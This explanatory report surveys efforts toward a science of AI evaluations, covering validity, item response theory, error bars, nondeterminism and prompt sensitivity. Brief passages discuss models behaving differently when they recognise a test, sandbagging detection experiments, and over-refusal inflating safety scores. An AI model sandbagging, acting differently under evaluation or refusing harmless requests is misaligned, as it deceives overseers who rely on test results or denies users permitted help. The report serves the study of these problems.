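# Calls for a science of AI evaluations: statistics, open code and reproducible results

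## What would a science of evaluations be, and why was it called for?

An evaluation, or eval, is a set of tasks for an AI model and a rule for scoring its answers or actions. Some evaluations are exams of several hundred multiple-choice questions. In others, the model works with software tools for hours, for example to break into a simulated company network, and the score measures how far it gets. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, defines evaluations broadly as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems".

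Companies and governments base decisions on evaluation results. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, describes the usual process for evaluating dangerous capabilities. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, that triggers an action, such as withholding the model from release. Many AI companies have put this process into responsible scaling policies, which tie safeguards to capability thresholds. A test score can therefore help determine whether a model goes on sale and what protections it carries. Yet Truong and Koyejo complain in *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook last updated in June 2026, that people rarely examine the quality of such measurements.

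The examples in the following table all concern one imaginary evaluation. It has 200 questions, and in each one a model has to find an error planted in a laboratory protocol. The model gets 140 right, or 70%.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One question or task in an evaluation | One planted error to find |
| Capability evaluation | A test of what a model can do | Whether the model can find the errors |
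| Propensity evaluation | A test of what a model tends to do | Whether the model, unasked, warns a user about a dangerous protocol |
| Elicitation | Adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a model shows the ability under test | Letting the model search the literature and reason at length |
| Construct validity | Whether a test measures what its makers say it measures | Whether finding planted errors amounts to skill in the laboratory |
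| Reproducibility | Getting the same result from the same code, items, model and settings | A second team runs the original files and also gets 70% |
| Replicability | Getting a consistent result when others run the test afresh, with new items, prompts or code | A second team writes 200 new questions and gets about 70% |
| Standard error | The typical distance, due to chance, between a measured average and the true average | About 3.2 percentage points |
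| Confidence interval | A range that, over many repetitions of the procedure, contains the true value at a stated rate, usually 95% | About 64% to 76% |
| Clustered standard error | A standard error that allows for items that come in related groups | Probably more than 3.2 points, if every ten questions share a protocol |
| Researcher degrees of freedom | Choices in a study that could reasonably have gone otherwise and that can change its result | Whether a half-right answer counts |
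| Preregistration | Recording hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data | Publishing the rule for half-right answers before the first run |
| Evaluation log | The full record of a run, with inputs, outputs, scores, model version and settings | A file with all 200 answers and how the scorer marked them |

### Apollo Research's call

*We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024), a post Apollo Research published on 22 January 2024, gave the movement its slogan. The post was explicitly a call for coordination, not a plan. Apollo Research complained that evaluation was still "much more an art than a science". Small changes in a prompt's format could move a score by several points, and sometimes by dozens.

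A deeper problem was that safety tests often try to measure the most a model can do, and testers had no good way to tell when they had reached it. Apollo Research's example was MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge. In late 2023 Google reported that its Gemini Ultra model had set a new record on MMLU, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4, with a new way of sampling and combining answers. With a simpler method, a majority vote over 32 sampled answers, GPT-4 still beat Gemini Ultra. Days later Microsoft published a prompting technique with which GPT-4 narrowly retook the record. If the prompting method determined which of two such closely watched models scored higher, a finding that some model could not do something dangerous might only mean that the testers had not tried hard enough.

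Apollo Research also considered whether evaluations would hold up in court. A company that cannot deploy a model because of a test result stands to lose a lot of money and may well challenge the decision in court. Evaluations in 2024 would not have withstood that scrutiny.

The proposed remedy was for evaluation to mature as aviation and other engineering fields had. In a nascent field, people explore procedures and define basic terms, and few standards exist. Aviation was nascent at the start of the twentieth century, when pioneers mainly wanted planes to fly reliably. During the maturation phase, companies, academics, auditors and policymakers agree informally on good practice, but not firmly enough to support comprehensive laws. Apollo Research dated this phase of aviation from about 1920 to 1950, which includes the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil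 Aviation Organization in 1944. A mature field, like aviation after about 1960, has formal standards and statistical confidence estimates, and the consequences of any given test result are clear in advance.

In a mature field, evaluators could answer questions that those of 2024 mostly could not. What exactly does the test measure, and do experts agree that it is a good measure? How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover? (A single prompt with no paraphrases covers very little.) Does the result hold under other conditions and when the test is rerun? Can the evaluator offer a statistical guarantee, such as a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad outcome under normal use? How well do results on current models predict the behaviour of future ones?

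For research, Apollo Research reduced all this to two questions: are we measuring the right quantity, and can we trust the result? The first is largely conceptual. A tester who wants to know whether a model uses violent language may collect the most blatant examples and miss the subtle ones. The second takes in coverage, bias, statistical significance and the gaps between elicitation methods. Physicists sometimes demand five standard deviations before they accept a finding. Apollo Research hoped that evaluators could one day make claims of that sort, such as that a model exceeds a danger threshold with a p-value below 0.00001. (If the model were in fact no higher than the threshold, chance would produce a result that extreme less than once in 100,000 tries.)

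### Early objections

Within weeks, the *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter from researchers in the older field of AI evaluation, applauded the initiative but had comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel".

The post partly answers the digest's complaint. Apollo Research credited researchers on fairness and accountability with documentation standards and auditing frameworks, and listed benchmarks (standard evaluations that many groups use to compare models) going back to 2009. When it called evaluations immature, it mainly meant tests for dangerous capabilities in language models, which were new. The complaint is strongest on psychometrics, the study of how to measure human abilities and traits, which the post did not mention. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* to the textbook by Truong and Koyejo treats any score as a claim about something nobody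 can observe directly, and points to a century of work on such claims in psychometrics, educational testing and philosophy. The AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) was still making this kind of complaint, faulting a new preprint for not crediting earlier work on releasing item-by-item results.

Readers who discussed Apollo's post online worried instead about scope. One suggested replacing "eval" with "experiment" throughout, to show how broad the word was. A propensity evaluation can concern any behaviour in any situation, and this reader doubted that a science of such tests was possible without a narrower target. Capability evaluations also cover three distinct questions: what people can get out of a model with today's tools, what they might get out of it in a few years if the developer made it widely available, and what a scheming model could do if it tried.

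In its reply, Apollo's side conceded that the idea had been hard to scope and that progress would require sub-categories. But it argued that a narrower title would only have raised the question of why other tests did not need the same care, since every kind of evaluation needs some reason for confidence in its results.

Others disputed the aviation comparison. An aircraft maker has to establish a lower bound, such as that a plane can safely fly a certain distance. A safety evaluator often wants to establish an upper bound, that a model cannot do something under any prompt or with any tool, which is much harder. Planes also operate in conditions that can mostly be described by a few numbers, such as temperature, pressure and speed, whereas people use language models in situations that vary in a great many ways. The reader who made this last point thought evaluators should get good at finding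 alarming demonstrations quickly, and should judge the science by whether it predicts what models will do. Apollo replied that better methods would improve demonstrations too, and that people will take a clean set of results as evidence of safety whatever the caveats. Apollo is probably right about how people will react, but that doesn't make upper bounds any easier to establish.

### Are we measuring the right quantity?

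More items and more runs will make a score more precise, but they cannot fix a test that measures the wrong thing. The biochemist Steph Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends two questions from graduate-school journal clubs, which are what the researchers actually measured and what claims that supports. For example, a standard laboratory test may show that treated cells contain less of a protein, but this does not prove that the treatment stopped the cells from making it, since they may be breaking it down faster.

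The same gap exists between an AI evaluation and the claims people draw from it. Naming the capital of Laos from memory is harder than picking it out of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane, so a high score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that a model could produce the answers without the options. Similarly, spotting errors planted in laboratory protocols doesn't show that a model can help someone fix a failed experiment. Batalis does not fault the evaluations, which can be well designed for their own purpose. The remedy is to run more tests where the inference is weakest.

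A measurement can also be accurate and still fail to predict behaviour outside the test. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024), a parallel call published seven weeks after Apollo's, opens with the Volkswagen cars that switched to a low-pollution mode when they detected laboratory conditions. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed. A language model that recognises an evaluation could likewise behave differently during the test.

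According to *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 79% of AI safety benchmarks reduce safety to a pass/fail rate, which ignores how severe each failure would be. Readers then mistake figures such as refusal rates for measures of real-world outcomes, although halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

Whether several benchmarks measure the same thing is partly an empirical question. In August 2026, two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, studied it by running 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*). Most of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The rest cover truthfulness, harm that depends on context, and over-refusal, which means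 turning down harmless requests that look harmful.

Item response theory comes from the testing of people. A plain percentage treats all questions alike, whereas this method estimates two numbers for each item and one for each model. An item's difficulty, *b*, is the level of ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that level. With θ for the model's ability, the formula is:

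P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model with ability 1 passes an item of difficulty 1 half the time. A model with ability 2 passes it 88% of the time if the item's discrimination is 2, but only 62% of the time if it is 0.5, so the item with higher discrimination separates the two models much better. Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from the full grid of passes and failures. "Ability" here means a tendency to give the response the benchmark rewards, which may be a refusal.

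Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied the method to each benchmark separately, so every model got eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden traits that would account for the correlations between scores. If models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on another, for example, a single trait may explain both results. One trait explained only 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

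| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | A language model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A trained text metric or classifier judges |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A program matches strings of text |

Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests, have a strong negative correlation with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (between −0.67 and −0.77). Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer could raise a model's average "safety" score by making it refuse more of everything. The problem can also arise within one benchmark. Ai2, a research institute, gives the example of WildJailbreak, where the harmful prompts mostly track safety and the harmless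 ones track general reasoning.

A benchmark's stated purpose did not reliably predict its factor. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench are both meant to test refusal of harmful requests, yet neither grouped with refusal strictness. One possible reason is that the three factors line up with three styles of scoring, shown in the last column of the table, so they may partly reflect the scorers and not the models. Factor analysis can help expose such problems. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes it as a check on whether a benchmark measures the intended capability coherently or picks up irrelevant influences, such as formatting or leaked test questions. But factor analysis cannot establish which traits the factors represent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their labels summaries of the pattern, not validated constructs, and they could not clearly decide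 between two factors and three.

Item response theory can be unreliable for AI benchmarks, which have many questions and few models, while human exams usually have thousands of test-takers and far fewer questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the estimation tools that scale to large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when the set of models is small or unusually distributed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar problem when they split their models into two halves. The 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other, and statistical constraints on the estimates raised this to 68%. Using item response theory also commits evaluators to a view of what "capability" means. *Position* (2025), a paper that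 asks evaluators to state their theory of capability, notes that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they miss different questions.

The study's practical results are encouraging. About ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate the full score on several benchmarks, at 1–3% of the usual cost. The method also helped to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately changes its behaviour under test. One check looked for the improbable pattern of a model failing easy items and passing hard ones. It caught at least 80% of runs in which a prompt had told the model to be extra cautious on selected items, but only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout. Comparing the results with the model's earlier ability estimate caught most of those runs. All of these models were following a prompt. The study did not include a model that had learned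 to evade the checks, which would be harder to catch.

### From a call to official language

The call's vocabulary had meanwhile entered regulation. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.1, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires signatories to ensure that their model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

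Internal validity means that results are as accurate as science allows within the test setting and free from methodological flaws. A company may show it with large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, or repeated runs under varied conditions. External validity means that results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company may show it by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. A company may show it through independent reproductions or by securely sharing its materials with the EU's AI Office. Apollo's question of whether a test measures the right quantity falls mostly under external validity, since the list has no separate entry for construct validity.

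The glossary gives these methods as examples and sets no minimum sample size. The requirement applies to the full risk assessment that a company must complete before it puts a model on the market, but not to lighter-touch evaluations during development. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its chairs assumed when drafting it that 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

Governments also adopted the language of measurement for their own cooperation. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" when ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, launched the body in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best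 practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to evolving priorities and the need to keep pace with the technology. *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, drew attention to the dropped word. Both descriptions are accurate, and the new name alone does not show how far the members' aims had changed. The Network's first guidance document, NAAIMES (2026), deals largely with capability evaluations and much less with propensity evaluations, which Apollo's early critic thought too varied for a single science.

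## How much of an evaluation score is chance?

A score usually changes a little when evaluators rerun a test, and it will probably change more if they replace the questions with new ones of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) showed how to calculate the size of these changes. Evan Miller, who works at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, treats evaluations as experiments. The statistics he recommends were standard in other sciences, but researchers reporting language model results tended to put the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be luck.

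### Miller's framework

Miller treats the items in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. Evaluators want to know the model's average score over that whole population, and the score on the actual items is an estimate of it. The score on item *i* has two parts:

s_i = x_i + ε_i

The item mean, x_i, is the average score the model would get over many attempts at the item. The random part, ε_i, is the difference between the score on one attempt and that mean. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time, the item mean is 0.8, and a single attempt scores either 1 (ε_i = +0.2) or 0 (ε_i = −0.8).

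An average score can therefore be off because the items happened to be easy or hard for the model, or because the model was lucky or unlucky on them. With *n* independent items, the two sources add up:

variance of the average = (variance of the item means + average variance of the luck) / n

The standard error is the square root of this. Evaluators don't have to separate the two sources to calculate it, because the spread of the observed scores already contains both. When every answer is right or wrong and a share *p* is right, the formula is:

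standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the imaginary 200-question evaluation, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

The formula fails when items come in related groups. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so ten questions on one passage carry less information than ten questions on ten passages. The clustered standard error corrects for this:

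clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same group, and s̄ is the overall average. If items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three evaluations:

| Evaluation | Items | Groups | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
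|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

MGSM repeats each of its 250 problems in ten languages. Accounting for this repetition makes the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 items give only about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

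Evaluators can also reduce the luck by having the model answer each item *K* times and averaging the results. This divides the luck term by *K* but leaves the variance of the item means unchanged. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Two answers per item then cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. On multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, evaluators can use the probability the model assigns to the correct option instead of sampling answers.

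Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the role of chance in a score. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word), and at zero the model always outputs the most probable one. Suppose a model's chances of success on the questions in a true/false test are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, every chance rounds to 0 or 1. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance of the questions' mean scores, from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single answer at the normal temperature. The evaluator has gained nothing and can no longer reduce the variance by averaging repeated answers. Lowering the temperature can also bias the score. If the chances are spread evenly from one third to 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero.

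### Comparing two models

Miller gives an example in which two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM. Each score has a naive standard error of 0.9 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.3 points. The gap of 2.7 points is more than twice that, so Dreadnought's lead looks statistically significant.

It isn't. The clustered standard errors are 1.6 and 1.5. Some of that uncertainty cancels, because both models answered the same items and tend to find the same ones hard. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores:

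standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

With a correlation of 0.37 between the two models' item scores, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points. The confidence interval for Dreadnought's lead runs from −0.7 to +6.1 points, which includes zero. Pairing requires item-by-item scores for both models but no extra runs.

The same reasoning tells evaluators how many items they need before they start:

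n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is the variance across items of the gap between the two models' item means, and each σ² term is the variance due to luck in one model's answers, divided by the number of answers per item. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With ω² at 1/9, no luck and a δ of 3 points, the formula gives about 969 items, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. This is a favourable case, because if each model gives one sampled answer per item, with the luck from his earlier example, the formula gives nearly 3,900.

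Even large benchmarks cannot always distinguish models with similar scores. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the scores of nine older models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for making 36 comparisons. The correction is needed because comparing more pairs makes it more likely that some gap will look significant by chance. Only overall scores were public, so Chandrahas could not compare the models question by question. A paired test of that kind might have found more of the gaps significant.

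### Small evaluations and zero failures

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws follows a bell curve. Many of the evaluations that matter most have few items, since expert-written tasks are expensive. MLE-bench, for example, has 75 machine-learning competitions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) agrees that evaluations need error bars and that Miller's method works with thousands of items, but objects to using it on small tests, where the error bars come out too short.

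Their evidence is a simulation in which they knew the true accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 artificial sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), making 80,000 sets in total. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The standard 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, were also too narrow.

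For independent right-or-wrong items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson score interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely. On small tests with clustered items, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters produced intervals that contained the true accuracy at the stated rate. The main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method because they draw the true accuracies from the same even distribution that it assumes. But when the researchers changed that distribution, the Bayesian method generally still did at least as well as the standard method.

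The choice between the Wilson interval and Miller's formula hardly matters for a middling score on a medium-sized test. For 140 right answers out of 200, the Wilson interval is about 63% to 76%, and Miller's formula gives 64% to 76%. The choice does matter near 0% and 100%, where safety results often lie.

Suppose a model completes 100 independent test runs without a dangerous failure. The standard formula gives √(0 × 1 / 100), a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the model never fails. Yet a model that fails 3% of the time would pass all 100 runs with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. An evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. (The two-sided intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend end slightly higher, at 3.6% or 3.7%.)

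If *n* runs produce no failures, they rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the sort of guarantee Apollo Research hoped for, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the evaluator needs about 47,000 runs in total.

Those figures assume that the runs are independent, that they come from the same mix of situations as real use, and that the scorer catches every failure. For example, without independence, the failure rate could be much higher. If the 100 runs were ten prompts repeated ten times, and each prompt always gave the same result, the evaluator would have only ten observations, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. The calculation also doesn't cover an attacker who searches for a prompt that causes a failure.

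### Items that nobody drew at random

A more basic weakness of Miller's framework is that it treats a test's questions as a random sample from a larger population. In practice, test makers write questions, collect them from exams or pick the ones that current models get wrong, and it is often unclear what the population would be.

In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that a single percentage can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, so the only error comes from chance variation between attempts. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them, so the choice of questions also contributes to the error.

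The difference can be large. The following table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, that Miller's formulas produce for 200 items with chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Answers per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 |

Two models can thus differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions even when the evidence is too weak to say which is better at that kind of question in general. Miller's standard error is right for the general claim but too large for a claim about only the questions in the benchmark.

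Keller and colleagues also propose a different way to estimate generalized accuracy, using generalized linear mixed models. These are regressions that can handle right-or-wrong outcomes and treat some quantities, here the questions' difficulties, as draws from a shared distribution. Like item response theory, they estimate the language models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. The team tested the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (academic questions in many languages). According to NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the work, the accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, but the intervals were often narrower.

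The mixed models also showed where the variation came from. Some of the language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. Their scores on the table task varied less between attempts at the same question, and more between questions, than their scores on the argument task. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels only weakly predicted which questions were hard for the models.

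The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which evaluators can only partly check. The two definitions clarify what an evaluator is claiming, but they don't make hand-picked questions a random sample. Safety decisions nearly always need the generalized figure, because the exact test questions won't come up in real use. For that figure, someone still has to argue that the questions represent the wider set.

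### Rerunning the same test

Chance matters more now that evaluations have moved from single answers to agents, models that work through a task in many steps with software tools. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured its effect on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three open-weight models with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Most papers report a single run, so a reported gain of two or three points may be due to chance alone.

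At the median level of variation, an evaluator needs about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Repeating runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which 500 problems are in the benchmark. For one agent that averaged 23.9%, the standard deviation between runs was 1.4 points, while Miller's formula gives a total standard error of 1.9 points, so variation between runs made up only about half of the total variance.

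Setting the temperature to zero did not stop the variation. Qwen3-32B still scored from 19.8% to 25.2% with the same scaffold. In one pair of runs, its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, until one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The two runs then used different search commands, and only one solved the problem. The study also supports Miller's warning about bias, since the average score of another model, DeepSWE-preview, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when the temperature went from 1.0 to zero.

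Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why temperature zero isn't deterministic in practice. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result slightly. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the order in which it adds depends on the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ.

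Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 matched. In a separate speed test, that software took 42 seconds instead of 26. An outside evaluator who reaches a model through a company's servers cannot switch to this software, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still treated the problem as unsolved in general use. Batch effects also matter at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they barely change token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly change those between 0.2 and 0.8.

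Making the arithmetic deterministic would make a run reproducible, but the result would still be only one sample of the model's possible results. If the model happened to take an unlucky path, every rerun would repeat it.

Newer models vary too, though by very different amounts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. It measures consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always passes 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent that passes every task three times out of five has the same accuracy but scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Developers can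 work on a known set of failures, but they cannot target failures that change from run to run, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out.

On the coding benchmark *EvoWeb* (2026), the standard deviation over three runs was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, whose scores were only 0.001 apart. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark of improvements to existing software, most agents varied little over five runs, including one that scored zero every time.

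Neither more runs nor more tasks will remove uncertainty that comes from the scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. For fixed combinations of model and scaffold, the figure was at least 0.93. For the underlying models, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because some models do better with one scaffold and some with another. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches:

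variance between models / (variance between models + model–scaffold variance / number of scaffolds)

If the two variances are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 0.67. For the benchmarks in the study, Hardy and colleagues estimated that unlimited extra tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. An evaluator who wants to rank models rather than finished products will often do better to spend money on more scaffolds than on more tasks.

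### How often evaluators report uncertainty

Most evaluators still don't estimate how much of a score is chance. Only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, according to a count that Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, cites in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, calls the adoption of statistical methods uneven.

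Arawjo noticed more error bars in AI companies' announcements in 2026, but they usually showed one standard error on either side of the score. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, though many readers assume it almost certainly does. Labels are often missing or vague. Anthropic described some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without giving a confidence level. If that means resampling the model's repeated answers to each problem, the bars reflect chance variation in the model's answers but not in the choice of problems. The only report Arawjo had seen with clearly labelled 95% intervals was from METR, an independent evaluator, and its error bars were so faint they were easy to miss.

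## How far do prompts and other choices change the result, and does preregistration help?

A standard error accounts for random variation in a model's answers and in the selection of test items, but not for the evaluator's choices, such as how to word the prompt, how to interpret the answer and which results to publish. These choices can change a score much more than chance does.

### Prompt formats

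Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of formatting alone. They kept the wording of each task and varied details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Answer". They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two Falcon models and GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks, with prompts that included solved examples. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between two equivalent formats, but across models and tasks the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points.

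Using the same prompt format for every model did not make comparisons fair, because a format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so error bars would not have shown that the ranking depended on the format.

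Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reported a smaller effect on MMLU, where changing the option labels from (A) to (1) or [A], or adding a space before the answer, could change accuracy by about 5%. The post was about Anthropic's own models but did not say which one produced the figure.

### Is the model unstable, or the scoring?

Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by checking which of the allowed answers the model considered most probable, not by reading what it wrote. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such rigid scoring causes much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the open model Gemma-2's score ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under probability scoring,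 with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

A language model judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable.

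Average scores can stay stable while results on individual questions change, because gains and losses on different questions largely cancel out. Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample of the answers, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the figure was 52%.

This helps to explain why Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, found large effects even with a language model as judge. They rephrased the text of each question about 20 times and tested eight open models of up to 34 billion parameters. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

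The last figure is a very strict measure. A model with an independent 95% chance of success on each of 21 wordings would get all 21 right only 34% of the time. In addition, a language model checked that each rephrasing kept the original meaning, and no human verified this. When Thakur and colleagues used other models to write, check and judge the rephrasings, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong in at least one wording fell from 46% to 34%. Many of the flips are probably real, but 38% is not an estimate of how Phi-4 would do on a typical rewording.

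Larger models seem less sensitive to prompt wording, at least on exams. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, using three prompts: the question alone, an instruction to act as an expert instructor and work through the options, and an instruction to answer with only a letter. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within 2 points across the three, but they scored about 98%, which left little room for change. The weaker QwQ-32B provides better evidence, with scores of 93.2%, 93.3% and 93.2%.

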